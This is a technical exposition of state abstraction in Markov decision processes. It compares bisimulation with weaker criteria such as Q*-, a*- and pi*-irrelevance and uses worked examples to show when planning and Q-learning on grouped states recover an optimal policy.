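# State abstraction without bisimulation and the transfer of policies to the original Markov decision process

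## Grouping states and carrying a policy back to the original problem

State abstraction makes a large decision problem smaller. Reinforcement learning and automated planning study agents, such as robots and elevator controllers, that choose one action after another to collect reward. Choosing well gets harder as the number of distinct situations, or states, grows. A state abstraction sorts these states into groups, and the agent plans or learns as though each group were a single state. For example, a delivery robot that ignores the colour of the walls has less to learn than one that tracks it. But the robot still has to drive around the actual building, so a good policy for the groups is useful only if it is also good in the original problem.

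Bisimulation is the classical condition that guarantees that an optimal policy for the grouped problem is also optimal in the original. Roughly, two states may share a group only if every action gives the same reward in both and leads to the same groups with the same probabilities. Few useful groupings satisfy this condition, so much later work studies groupings that violate it, some of which still yield good policies and some of which don't.

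### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard mathematical model of such a problem. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s' \mid s,a)$ giving the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward function $R(s,a)$ giving the expected immediate reward, and a discount factor $\gamma$ with $0 \le \gamma < 1$. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. A reward that arrives $k$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

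A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action $\pi(s)$ in every state. Its value $V^\pi(s)$ is the discounted reward that the agent can expect to collect by starting in $s$ and following the rule:

$$V^\pi(s) = R(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,\pi(s))\, V^\pi(s').$$

The optimal value $V^*(s)$ is the highest that any policy achieves from $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ once and acting optimally from then on. The two define each other through the Bellman optimality equations:

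$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s'), \qquad V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a).$$

A policy is optimal if in every state it takes an action with the highest $Q^*$.

An agent that already has $T$ and $R$ can solve these equations without taking a step in the world, and this is planning. An agent without them has to learn from experience. The best-known method is Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ and, each time action $a$ takes it from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, adjusts one entry:

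$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

Here $\alpha$ is a step size between 0 and 1. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, the table converges to $Q^*$.

### Blocks, weightings and lifted policies

The ground MDP is the original problem. A state abstraction is a function $\phi$ that sends each ground state $s$ to an abstract state $\phi(s)$, and a block is the set of ground states that $\phi$ sends to the same abstract state. These definitions are the same whether a designer writes $\phi$ by hand, an algorithm computes it, or a neural network learns it.

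Planning over blocks takes rewards and transition probabilities for blocks, and the ground states inside one block may differ in both. The usual remedy is to average. A weighting $w$ gives each ground state a non-negative number, such that the numbers within each block add up to 1. Congeduti and Oliehoek, in *A Cross-Field Review of State Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes*, write the averages for a block $\bar s$ as

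$$\bar R_w(\bar s,a) = \sum_{s \in \bar s} w(s)\,R(s,a), \qquad \bar T_w(\bar s' \mid \bar s,a) = \sum_{s \in \bar s} w(s) \sum_{s' \in \bar s'} T(s' \mid s,a).$$

The averaged reward and transition functions define the abstract MDP. The weights on the states in a block can be equal or proportional to how often the agent visits each state, and different weights can produce abstract MDPs with different optimal policies. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (Hutter, 2014) also lets the weights depend on the action. Any choice of weights gives an MDP by construction, even when the actual sequence of blocks the agent passes through is not Markov.

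Carrying a policy back is easy. If $\bar\pi$ picks an action for each block, the lifted policy $\pi(s) = \bar\pi(\phi(s))$ takes that action in every ground state in the block.

Lifting in this sense assumes that the abstract and ground MDPs have the same actions. But a designer's abstract MDP may have actions such as "go to the next room", each of which takes many ground steps. Options are the standard way to describe such actions. An option consists of a temporary policy, a set of states where it may start, and a probability of stopping in each state. For example, "step forward until you reach the door" is an option that may start anywhere in a room and stops with probability 1 at the door.

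### A room whose wall colour does not matter

Bisimulation for MDPs goes back to Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, who adapted a method for shrinking automata and pointed out a close relative in the theory of Markov chains, where the name is lumpability. An abstraction $\phi$ is a bisimulation if, for any two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ in the same block, every action $a$ and every block $B$,

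$$R(s_1,a) = R(s_2,a) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{s' \in B} T(s' \mid s_1,a) = \sum_{s' \in B} T(s' \mid s_2,a).$$

An abstraction that breaks either equation is inconsistent.

Suppose a robot is in a room with one door. It is either far from the door or at it, and the problem ends when it goes outside. The walls are either red or blue; a coin toss decides the colour before the robot starts, and the colour never changes. There are five ground states: far-red, far-blue, door-red, door-blue and outside. The robot can step forward or wait. Stepping forward from the far position gets it to the door with probability 0.8; otherwise the wheels slip and it stays where it is. Stepping forward at the door takes it outside and gives a reward of 1. Waiting changes nothing and gives no reward. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9.

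Now let $\phi$ drop the colour, which leaves three blocks: far, door and outside. Rewards match within each block. A forward step from far-red can lead to door-red but never to door-blue, and the reverse holds from far-blue, so no ground state outside the far block is reachable in one step from both. The abstraction is still a bisimulation, because the definition sums probabilities over whole blocks and both states reach the door block with probability 0.8. The choice of weighting therefore doesn't matter, since the numbers being averaged are equal. In the abstract MDP, the door block has value 1, and the far block has value $0.72/0.82 \approx 0.88$ if the robot steps forward and about 0.79 if it waits once first. The best policy steps forward everywhere, and its lifted version is optimal in all five ground states.

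The same holds in general, and the proof is short. Hutter gives a version that covers whole histories of observations as well as states. Let $\bar Q^*$ be the optimal action values of the abstract MDP, and let $\delta$ be the largest gap between $\bar Q^*(\phi(s),a)$ and $Q^*(s,a)$ over all states and actions. State values are maxima over actions, so they also differ by at most $\delta$. The value $Q^*(s,a)$ is a reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state. Under bisimulation, the reward and the probability of reaching each block are the same as in the abstract MDP. The two action values can therefore differ only through the value of the next state, which is off by at most $\delta$ and is multiplied by $\gamma$. Every gap is then at most $\gamma\delta$, including the largest, so $\delta \le \gamma\delta$. Because $\gamma$ is less than 1, $\delta$ must be 0. The abstract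 and ground values agree exactly, and therefore so do the best actions.

### Changing one transition

Suppose the blue room has a thick carpet, so stepping forward from far-blue succeeds with probability 0.2 instead of 0.8, and nothing else changes. Far-red and far-blue now reach the door block with different probabilities, so the colour-blind abstraction is inconsistent.

The grouped process is also no longer Markov. A robot that observes only its block reaches the door on its first forward step with probability 0.5, because the two colours are equally likely. If that step fails, the room is probably blue, with odds of 4 to 1, and the second attempt succeeds with probability only 0.32. After two failures, the probability of success falls to about 0.24. The chance of getting from the far block to the door block therefore depends on how many attempts have already failed, which no fixed transition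 probability between blocks can reproduce. Congeduti and Oliehoek state that, in general, the grouped process is Markov if and only if the states in each block have equal block-to-block transition probabilities for every action.

The value of the far block now depends on the weighting. With equal weights, the step succeeds half the time in the abstract MDP and the far block has value 0.82. Weighting by visits gives blue a weight of 0.8, because a robot that always steps forward needs 1.25 attempts on average in a red room and 5 in a blue one. The averaged success probability then drops to 0.32 and the value to 0.74. The true expected value before the robot's first attempt is 0.76. Congeduti and Oliehoek object to fixed weightings because they ignore the history, and warn that the resulting policy can lose arbitrarily much in the worst case. Here the policy loses nothing, because stepping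 forward is the best action in both colours and in both abstract MDPs, although the abstract MDPs give it the wrong value.

### Why so few groupings qualify

Bisimulation can keep the colours apart even when this makes no difference to the optimal values. Suppose we replace the carpet, which changed the value of the far state, with an alarm button. Pressing it leaves the robot where it is and costs 5 in a red room and 6 in a blue one. No sensible policy ever presses it, so the optimal values are the same as in the original room. But bisimulation requires costs to match for every action, so red and blue states must now go into separate blocks at both positions. This brings the number of blocks back to five, with no compression. Bisimulation is stricter than good behaviour requires mainly because it compares every action, whereas the weaker criteria compare only optimal values or optimal actions.

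Splitting a block can also force splits in the states that lead to it. Suppose the carpet is back and a corridor of ten cells leads to the far position, again with the wall colour constant throughout. The red and blue versions of the last corridor cell lead to different blocks, far-red and far-blue, so that cell must split by colour. The cell before it must then split too, and so on back along the corridor. The slow carpet therefore doubles the number of blocks in the corridor, even though colour has no effect on how the robot moves there.

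Dean and Givan's algorithm automates this process. It starts by grouping states with identical immediate rewards, then looks for a block whose states differ in their probability of reaching some other block, splits it, and repeats until no such block remains. In the carpeted room without the corridor, it stops at four blocks, with the two door states still together. Dean and Givan proved that the result is the unique coarsest bisimulation, so no bisimulation of a given MDP can have fewer blocks. Finding it is NP-hard when Boolean variables describe the states and logical formulas describe the blocks.

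A grouping can also fail where a coarser one works. Abel's doctoral dissertation, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), gives the example of an agent walking up a wide hallway towards an exit at the far end. The agent's sideways position is irrelevant, so merging each row of the grid into one block is harmless. Abel merges only one row, and the grouped process is then not Markov, because the cell the agent reaches by stepping up out of that row depends on the sideways position that the merging discarded.

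Bisimulation also compares actions by name. Two mirror-image states, where "left" in one does what "right" does in the other, do not match under this definition. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, gives the example of walking, where advancing the free leg takes a right-leg command when the left leg is planted and a left-leg command when the right leg is. Catching such cases means grouping state-action pairs instead of states alone. Congeduti and Oliehoek conclude that in most real problems few or no states are similar enough for an exact grouping to shrink the problem much.

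### Expressing, planning and learning

For an inconsistent abstraction, asking whether it "works" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

One question is whether the abstraction can express an optimal policy, meaning that some lifted policy is optimal in the ground MDP. Starre (2025), in *Lost in abstraction*, describes a robot that has to carry coffee across a three-by-three grid to a researcher. The robot needs to know only its column, because in every row it should move right twice and hand over the coffee. If a trashcan is placed in the middle cell, a robot in the first column should still move right from the top or bottom row, but from the middle row it has to go around. No policy with one action per column does both. When an abstraction fails in this way, no planner or learning algorithm confined to its blocks can find an optimal policy. Abel points out that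 being able to represent a good policy is necessary for learning one but not sufficient.

A separate question for planning is whether the best policy of the abstract MDP, once lifted, is optimal in the ground MDP. Planning uses no noisy data, so any error comes from the averaged rewards and transitions. Whether the lifted policy is optimal can therefore depend on the weighting as well as on $\phi$.

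Then there is learning. The agent acts in the ground MDP, passes each state through $\phi$, and updates its estimates for blocks:

$$Q(\phi(s),a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(\phi(s),a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(\phi(s'),a')\right].$$

The agent in this loop learns from data generated by the grouped process, not by an abstract MDP. Starre stresses that such an agent is in a partially observable MDP, where it has only partial information about the current state. Its samples from a block may not be independent or identically distributed, so the usual guarantees for learning in an MDP do not automatically apply. The agent's behaviour also determines how the states in a block are weighted. In the carpeted room, a Q-learner that always steps forward makes four times as many attempts in blue rooms as in red ones. With a small step size, its estimate for the far block stays near 0.74, while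 a planner using equal weights computes 0.82.

Under bisimulation the answer to all three questions is yes. In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman restate this result for planning and learning from their earlier work. They cover planning and learning in separate theorems. The separation is justified because, under one criterion weaker than bisimulation, planning always finds an optimal policy but the estimates in Q-learning may not converge.

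## Exact conditions weaker than bisimulation that still guarantee an optimal policy

Two states can behave differently and still be safe to merge, because the agent needs only one good action for both. Researchers had proposed many rules for merging states on this basis before Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) reduced them to five criteria in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* and worked out which are safe for planning and which for Q-learning.

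### The five criteria

Each criterion is a requirement on any two ground states $s_1$ and $s_2$ in the same block. From strictest to loosest, they are:

1. Bisimulation: equal rewards and equal block-to-block transition probabilities for every action.
2. Equal $Q^\pi$ for every policy: $Q^\pi(s_1,a) = Q^\pi(s_2,a)$ for every action $a$ and every policy $\pi$, where $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the value of taking $a$ once in $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on.
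3. $Q^*$-irrelevance: $Q^*(s_1,a) = Q^*(s_2,a)$ for every action $a$.
4. $a^*$-irrelevance: the same action is optimal in both states, and $V^*(s_1) = V^*(s_2)$.
5. $\pi^*$-irrelevance: the same action is optimal in both states, whatever its value in each.

The names of these conditions vary in the literature. For example, Majeed (2021), in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, uses "Q-uniform" for what Li and colleagues call $Q^*$-irrelevance, and "value and policy-uniform" for what they call $a^*$-irrelevance.

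Li and colleagues proved that an abstraction that satisfies one criterion also satisfies all the looser ones. If two states have equal $Q^\pi$ for every policy, they also have equal $Q^\pi$ for the optimal policy, which gives $Q^*$-irrelevance. If every action has the same optimal value in both states, the states share a best action with the same value, which gives $a^*$-irrelevance. Dropping the requirement that the values match leaves $\pi^*$-irrelevance.

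Hutter proves that bisimilar states have equal $Q^\pi$ under every policy that takes the same action throughout each block. Abel restates the second criterion with no limit on the policies, and bisimulation does not imply that version. In the original room, for example, wall colour makes no difference, so far-red and far-blue are bisimilar. But under a policy that waits forever at door-blue and steps forward everywhere else, stepping forward is worth 0.88 from far-red and 0 from far-blue.

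The ordering still holds under that restriction, but the next step needs a new argument because the optimal policy might not take the same action in every state of a block. The argument uses policy iteration, which computes a policy's action values, switches every state to the action with the highest value, and repeats. In a finite MDP, it ends at an optimal policy. If it starts from a policy with one action per block, the restricted criterion makes the action values equal across each block, so the improved policy can also take one action per block. The same holds in every later round, so the last round's action values, which are $Q^*$, are also equal across each block.

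Two variations on the robot's room show that the criteria differ. With the alarm button, the colour-blind abstraction satisfies $a^*$-irrelevance but not $Q^*$-irrelevance. Stepping forward is best in both colours and has the same value, but pressing the button has value −4.21 in far-red and −5.21 in far-blue. With the carpet, the abstraction satisfies only $\pi^*$-irrelevance, because stepping forward is still best but the far state has value 0.88 in a red room and 0.64 in a blue one.

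For an abstraction that satisfies $Q^*$-irrelevance and neither of the stricter criteria, suppose a forward step always succeeds, and takes the robot from far-red to a north hall and from far-blue to a south hall. One more step from either hall leads outside, for a reward of 1. Merge the two far states and keep the halls apart. Stepping forward from the far block is worth 0.9 in both colours and waiting once is worth 0.81, so $Q^*$-irrelevance holds. But the two far states lead to different blocks, which breaks bisimulation, and a policy that waits forever in the south hall makes far-red worth 0.9 and far-blue worth 0. (Merging the halls as well would restore bisimulation.)

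$a^*$-irrelevance can compress a state space much more than $Q^*$-irrelevance. Walsh and colleagues describe a grid world whose state consists of the coordinates X and Y, a Color and a Counter. Color and Counter each take $d$ values. One action raises Counter with a penalty of 1, and another raises Color with a penalty that grows with the current Color. Neither variable affects the best action or its value, but Color affects the value of the action that raises it. $Q^*$-irrelevance can therefore discard only Counter, while $a^*$-irrelevance discards both. With $d = 10$, each grid position has 100 ground states, which $Q^*$-irrelevance groups into 10 blocks and $a^*$-irrelevance into 1. $\pi^*$-irrelevance keeps only X, but planning with that grouping produces a suboptimal policy.

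### Planning and Q-learning give different answers

Li and colleagues' results, as Walsh and colleagues restate them, are as follows.

| Criterion | Planning in the abstract MDP | Q-learning on blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Bisimulation | Optimal in the ground MDP | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Equal $Q^\pi$ for every policy | Optimal in the ground MDP | Converges to an optimal policy |
| $Q^*$-irrelevance | Optimal in the ground MDP | Converges to an optimal policy |
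| $a^*$-irrelevance | Optimal in the ground MDP | May not converge, but the greedy policy is optimal |
| $\pi^*$-irrelevance | Can be suboptimal | Can converge to a suboptimal policy |

The greedy policy takes the action with the highest table entry in each block.

The table describes the policy that a planner or learner finds. Abel's overview of abstraction types lists a value loss of zero for $\pi^*$-irrelevance, which is consistent with the last row because Abel measures the gap between $V^*$ and the value of the best policy that the abstraction can express. That gap is zero by definition, since one action per block is enough to act optimally. Walsh and colleagues add that policy search, which compares whole policies by the reward they collect instead of estimating values, may still work under $\pi^*$-irrelevance.

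### Why equal action values are enough

The proof for $Q^*$-irrelevance is shorter than the one for bisimulation. Suppose $Q^*$ is constant on blocks, and write $q(\bar s,a)$ for its common value in block $\bar s$ and $v(\bar s)$ for the largest of these over actions. Every ground state $s$ in the block satisfies

$$q(\bar s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{\bar s'} \Big[\sum_{s' \in \bar s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\Big]\, v(\bar s').$$

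The rewards and the transition probabilities on the right may differ from state to state, but the total may not. Now multiply each state's equation by its weight $w(s)$ and add up over the block. The left side does not change, since it is an average of equal numbers. On the right, the averages are the reward and transition functions of the abstract MDP:

$$q(\bar s,a) = \bar R_w(\bar s,a) + \gamma \sum_{\bar s'} \bar T_w(\bar s' \mid \bar s,a)\, v(\bar s').$$

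This is the Bellman optimality equation of the abstract MDP. That equation has only one solution, so $q$ is the abstract MDP's optimal value function. Planning therefore recovers the exact ground values and the optimal policy under any weighting. Different weightings give abstract MDPs with different rewards and transitions, but all of them have the same solution.

Hutter proves this more generally, for any process whose next observation and reward can depend on the whole history, provided that histories in the same block have equal optimal action values. Hutter suggests that this may explain why algorithms designed for MDPs often do well on problems that aren't MDPs.

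### Four states that violate bisimulation

Hutter illustrates this with a process of four states, 00, 01, 10 and 11. The abstraction keeps the second digit, so 00 and 10 form block 0, and 01 and 11 form block 1. Actions have no effect. At $\gamma = 0.5$ the process is as follows.

| State | Block | Chance of moving to block 0 | Chance of moving to block 1 | Reward | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
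| 00 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 01 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5/6 | 4/3 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4/3 |

These values satisfy the Bellman equation. State 00 has value $\tfrac16 + \tfrac12\left(\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac43\right) = \tfrac23$, and state 10 has value $0 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac43 = \tfrac23$. In block 1, state 01 has value $\tfrac56 + \tfrac12 = \tfrac43$ and state 11 has value $1 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23 = \tfrac43$. For a general discount factor $\gamma$, the block values are $\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$ and $1/(1-\gamma^2)$. The rewards of 10 and 11 are still 0 and 1, the reward of 00 is $\gamma/(2+2\gamma)$, and the reward of 01 is $(2+\gamma)/(2+2\gamma)$.

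The two states of block 0 have different rewards, and they move to block 1 with probabilities 1/2 and 1, so this is far from a bisimulation. The sequence of blocks is not Markov either. A process that starts in 00 stays in block 0 with probability 1/2, by moving to 10, and from 10 it always leaves. Its probability of staying in block 0 is therefore 1/2 on the first step and, if it is still there, 0 on the second.

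Yet the abstract MDP has the right values, whatever the weighting. Give state 00 a weight of $p$ and state 10 a weight of $1-p$. Block 0 then has reward $p/6$ and stays put with probability $p/2$, and its value is

$$\frac p6 + \frac12\left[\frac p2\cdot\frac23 + \Big(1-\frac p2\Big)\frac43\right] = \frac p6 + \frac23 - \frac p6 = \frac23.$$

More weight on 00 raises the average reward and lowers the average value of what comes next by exactly the same amount. With $p = 0$ the abstract process always leaves block 0 and earns nothing there, while with $p = 1$ it earns 1/6 and stays half the time. These two abstract processes have different dynamics but identical values.

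Since actions have no effect, every policy has the same value, and the abstraction satisfies the second criterion as well as the third. Adding a second action that moves the process in the same way but gives 0.1 less reward turns the example into a decision problem. The new action's optimal value is 0.57 throughout block 0 and 1.23 throughout block 1, so $Q^*$-irrelevance still holds, and planning with any weighting picks the action with the higher reward.

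### When only the best action and its value match

Under $a^*$-irrelevance, the averaging argument no longer covers every action. A suboptimal action may have different values in different states of a block, and its value in the abstract MDP is then a weighted average that matches none of them. In the room with the alarm button, the abstract value of pressing it in the far block can be anywhere from −5.21 to −4.21, depending on the weighting. Hutter uses a longer argument to prove that the abstract optimal policy is still optimal in the original MDP.

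Let $\pi_0$ be the policy that takes each block's shared optimal action $a_0$. Each ground state satisfies $V^*(s) = R(s,a_0) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a_0) V^*(s')$. Since $V^*$ is constant on blocks, averaging this equation over a block with the weights that define the abstract MDP gives the abstract MDP's Bellman equation for $\pi_0$. So $\pi_0$ has value exactly $V^*$ in the abstract MDP.

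To show that $\pi_0$ is optimal in the abstract MDP, we must also show that no other action looks better after averaging. The abstract value of taking an action $a$ once in block $\bar s$ and following $\pi_0$ afterwards is the average of $Q^*(s,a)$ over the states in the block. Each $Q^*(s,a)$ is at most $V^*(s)$, which is the same for the whole block, so the average is also at most $V^*(s)$. No single deviation from $\pi_0$ helps, so the values of $\pi_0$ satisfy the Bellman optimality equation. That equation has a unique solution, so $\pi_0$ is optimal in the abstract MDP.

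Ties need a separate check. If another action $a$ also reaches the top value in the abstract MDP, then the weighted average of $Q^*(s,a)$ over the block equals $V^*$. No term in the average is larger than $V^*$, so every state with positive weight must have $Q^*(s,a) = V^*(s)$, and $a$ is optimal there too. In a state with zero weight, $a$ may not be optimal, so a planner that breaks the tie towards $a$ could choose a suboptimal action. This cannot happen if every state in the block has positive weight.

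The proof relies from the start on $V^*$ being constant within each block. If it varied, the value of moving to a block would depend on which of its states the agent entered, but the abstract MDP has only one value for the whole block. This is why $\pi^*$-irrelevance, which allows such variation, does not guarantee an optimal policy.

### What Q-learning converges to

In Q-learning on blocks, the agent's visits determine how the ground states in each block are weighted, which does no harm under $Q^*$-irrelevance. Suppose the table already holds $Q^*$. A sample of action $a$ from ground state $s$ gives the target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(\phi(s'),a')$, whose expected value is $Q^*(s,a)$. This value is the same for every state in the block, so the expected correction is zero whichever of those states the agent visits. If the table is off by at most $\delta$, the expected target is off by at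 most $\gamma\delta$ for every state, so the errors tend to shrink.

Majeed and Hutter (2018), in *On Q-Learning Convergence for Non-Markov Decision Processes*, proved that Q-learning converges when $Q^*$ is constant on blocks, for a class of problems much broader than grouped finite MDPs, including some that change over time and some with infinitely many hidden states. They state that this condition is necessary as well as sufficient. If convergence means convergence to $Q^*$, necessity follows because a table with one entry per block for each action cannot hold two different values for that action in the same block.

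Similar reasoning covers an agent that estimates the abstract MDP by counting transitions and rewards and then plans in it. Hutter shows that, under weak conditions, the estimate converges to an abstract MDP whose weights reflect how often the agent was in each situation. One sufficient condition is that the observed transitions settle into stable long-run frequencies and that the agent keeps trying each action in each block. The agent has little control over these weights, but under $Q^*$-irrelevance any weights give an optimal policy.

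With $a^*$-irrelevance, the entries for suboptimal actions may never settle. This can happen in the alarm button example if the robot chooses at the start between a red and a blue room, and both choices are equally good. If it keeps alternating between favouring red rooms and favouring blue ones, with each stretch much longer than the last, the entry for pressing the button keeps swinging between values near −4.21 and near −5.21. The greedy policy is unaffected, because stepping forward has the same expected target in both colours and the entry for the button stays well below that target.

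A fixed behaviour policy stops the swings because the share of visits to each ground state then settles down. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Reinforcement Learning with Soft State Aggregation*, proved more generally that if the sequence of states, actions and rewards has stable long-run frequencies, Q-learning converges to the solution of the MDP built from the limiting probabilities and payoffs. *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* (2023) extends the convergence result to ergodic processes without the Markov property (roughly, those whose long-run averages settle down regardless of the starting point). *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* (2026) extends the analysis to agents that estimate values as a weighted sum of features, although Q-learning with such estimates does not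 converge in general.

These theorems identify the table that learning converges to, but the policy read from that table may still be poor. In the room with the alarm button, a fixed behaviour policy that enters red and blue rooms equally often brings the entry for pressing the button in the far block to −4.71. This is not the true value in either colour, but it is too low to mislead the robot. Under $\pi^*$-irrelevance, the same kind of averaging can change which action looks best. Requiring a fixed behaviour policy is also restrictive, since most learning agents act more greedily as their estimates improve.

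### Checking the criteria requires the solution

The weaker criteria are harder to check in practice than bisimulation. Bisimulation is a property of rewards and transitions, so an algorithm such as Dean and Givan's can compute one from a model of the ground MDP. $Q^*$-irrelevance and $a^*$-irrelevance are properties of the optimal values. An agent that could check them would already know $Q^*$, and could choose the best action in every state without grouping any states. Hutter also notes that using an abstract MDP is pointless once $Q^*$ is known.

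Solving the abstract MDP doesn't show whether the criterion holds, either. If all the ground states are in a single block, the resulting one-state MDP still has a Bellman equation with an exact solution, however bad its policy is in the ground MDP.

Renaming actions, which would let mirror-image states share a block, does not avoid the problem. Hutter points out that one could relabel the actions separately in each state so that the optimal action always has the same name. States would then need only the same $V^*$ to satisfy $a^*$-irrelevance, but constructing this relabelling requires already knowing the optimal policy.

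One condition concerns only the transitions and does not require $Q^*$. *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) represents each abstract state as a probability distribution over ground states and requires every transition distribution $T(\cdot \mid s,a)$ to be a linear combination of these distributions. The value of any policy in the abstract chain is then a weighted average of its values in the ground states. For example, if all transition distributions are mixtures of the same two distributions, two abstract states are enough, however many different mixtures occur.

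Zhao and colleagues call this condition strictly weaker than the one for an MDP homomorphism, the version of bisimulation that also groups actions. The coloured room suggests that neither condition implies the other. Waiting leaves the robot where it is, so each of the four states inside the room has its own transition distribution, and the step through the door adds a fifth. These five distributions are linearly independent, so the condition requires five abstract states and gives no compression, while bisimulation needs only three. The policy in this method still chooses an action for each ground state. The smaller chain reduces the computation needed to evaluate policies, but the method doesn't produce a policy on blocks that could be lifted.

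One way to still make use of the value-based criteria is to compute $Q^*$ once and reuse the grouping. Walsh and colleagues solve a sample of related problems and apply a criterion to each solution. They record which state variables matter in at least one of the problems, and drop the rest in new problems of the same kind. They call the computation needed to find $Q^*$- and $a^*$-irrelevant groupings "daunting", but justify it by the savings on later problems. Their guarantees assume a large sample. If the sample is small, or the new problem is unusual, the retained variables may not be enough to find the optimal policy.

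The other is to search among candidate groupings, as Hutter outlines. The learner combines two candidates so that two states share a block only if both candidates put them together. If either candidate satisfies $Q^*$-irrelevance, so does the combination, because splitting a block cannot make equal values unequal. The abstract MDP of the combination then has the true optimal values, and the learner can reject any candidate that merges blocks with different values. This method never tests whether a grouping is Markov, but at least one candidate must satisfy $Q^*$-irrelevance, and an exact comparison needs unlimited data. The combination can also have as many blocks as the product of the two candidates' block counts, so each comparison may involve learning a much larger MDP than the one the search is meant to find.

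## Why a grouping that can express the best policy may teach a worse one

Under $\pi^*$-irrelevance, choosing one action per block is enough to act optimally, but planning and Q-learning can both produce a worse policy. This can happen because merging states hides where an action leads, or because each action's value is averaged over a different mix of ground states.

### Two actions that seem to lead to the same place

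*State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005) introduced $\pi^*$-irrelevance under the name "policy irrelevance" and gave a four-state example of how it can fail. The state consists of two variables, X and Y, each 0 or 1. The agent acts once with X = 0 and once with X = 1, and then the episode ends. The two actions are "solid" and "dashed", named after the arrows in the paper's diagram. Rewards are not discounted.

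| State | Solid | Dashed |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0, either value of Y | Pays 0, leads to the rich state | Pays 1, leads to the poor state |
| Rich state (X = 1) | Pays 3 | Pays 3 |
| Poor state (X = 1) | Pays 0 | Pays 1 |

An agent that starts with solid collects 3, while one that starts with dashed collects at most 2. One optimal policy ignores Y, taking solid when X = 0 and dashed when X = 1. The abstraction that keeps only X therefore satisfies $\pi^*$-irrelevance.

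To plan with that abstraction, we give the rich state a weight of $p$ and the poor state a weight of $1-p$. In the X = 1 block, dashed is worth $3p + (1-p) = 1+2p$ and solid is worth $3p$, which is never more, so the block has value $1+2p$. Both actions in the X = 0 block lead to the X = 1 block, so solid is worth $0 + (1+2p)$ and dashed is worth $1 + (1+2p)$. Dashed is therefore better by 1 for every $p$. The lifted policy takes dashed twice and collects 2, while the best policy collects 3.

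No choice of weights fixes this. Weights that depend on the action change only the value of the X = 1 block, which enters both sides of the comparison equally. Discounting doesn't help either. At $\gamma = 0.9$, solid is worth 2.7 and dashed 1.9 in the original MDP, but in the abstract MDP dashed is still ahead by 1.

Q-learning makes the same mistake. Suppose the agent takes a random action 10% of the time and the action with the highest entry otherwise. It then reaches the poor state in 95% of episodes, and its entry for dashed in the X = 1 block settles near 1.1. In the X = 0 block, its entries settle near 2.1 for dashed and 1.1 for solid, although solid is worth 3. More exploration would raise both entries by the same amount.

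The abstraction fails because it merges a state of value 3 with a state of value 1, which $a^*$-irrelevance would not allow. To avoid this, Jong and Stone use each abstraction only inside an option, which the agent can choose not to take.

### A different weighting for each action

Hutter gives an even smaller counterexample, in which the weighting itself causes the failure. It has two ground states, 0 and 1, and two actions, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The discount factor is 0, so only the immediate reward counts.

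| Action | Reward in state 0 | Reward in state 1 | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | 1/6 | 1 | Always 0 |
| $\beta$ | 0 | 1/2 | 0 or 1, with equal probability |

Action $\alpha$ gives a higher reward than $\beta$ in both states. We merge the two states into a single block and weight each action's rewards by the fraction of time the agent would spend in each state if it always took that action. An agent that always takes $\alpha$ stays in state 0, so $\alpha$ has an abstract reward of 1/6. An agent that always takes $\beta$ spends half its time in each state, so $\beta$ has an abstract reward of $\tfrac12\cdot 0 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 = \tfrac14$. The best abstract policy therefore takes $\beta$, even though it is the worse action in both ground states.

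The comparison is unfair because it evaluates $\alpha$ only in the low-reward state, but evaluates $\beta$ half the time in the high-reward state. Weighting the states the same way for both actions removes the problem. If state 1 has weight $w$, $\alpha$ is worth $\tfrac16 + \tfrac56 w$ and $\beta$ is worth $\tfrac12 w$, so $\alpha$ is better for every $w$ between 0 and 1. Jong and Stone's example cannot be fixed this way.

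A learner can produce these lopsided weights without anyone choosing them. Suppose it takes $\alpha$ for a long stretch, then $\beta$ for a long stretch, and updates only the entry for the action it takes. The entries for $\alpha$ and $\beta$ end up near 1/6 and 1/4. If it then stops exploring, it takes $\beta$ forever. A learner that picks actions at random on every step samples both from the same mix of states and finds that $\alpha$ is better.

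Hutter's numbers work for any discount factor below 2/5. Above that, giving up 1/6 in state 0 for an even chance of reaching state 1 yields a higher return, so $\alpha$ is no longer optimal there. Other examples cover every discount factor below 1. In all of them, the optimal values must differ within the block, as they do here (1/6 and 1). Otherwise, $a^*$-irrelevance would hold and planning would find the right action.

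### The behaviour policy chooses the abstract MDP

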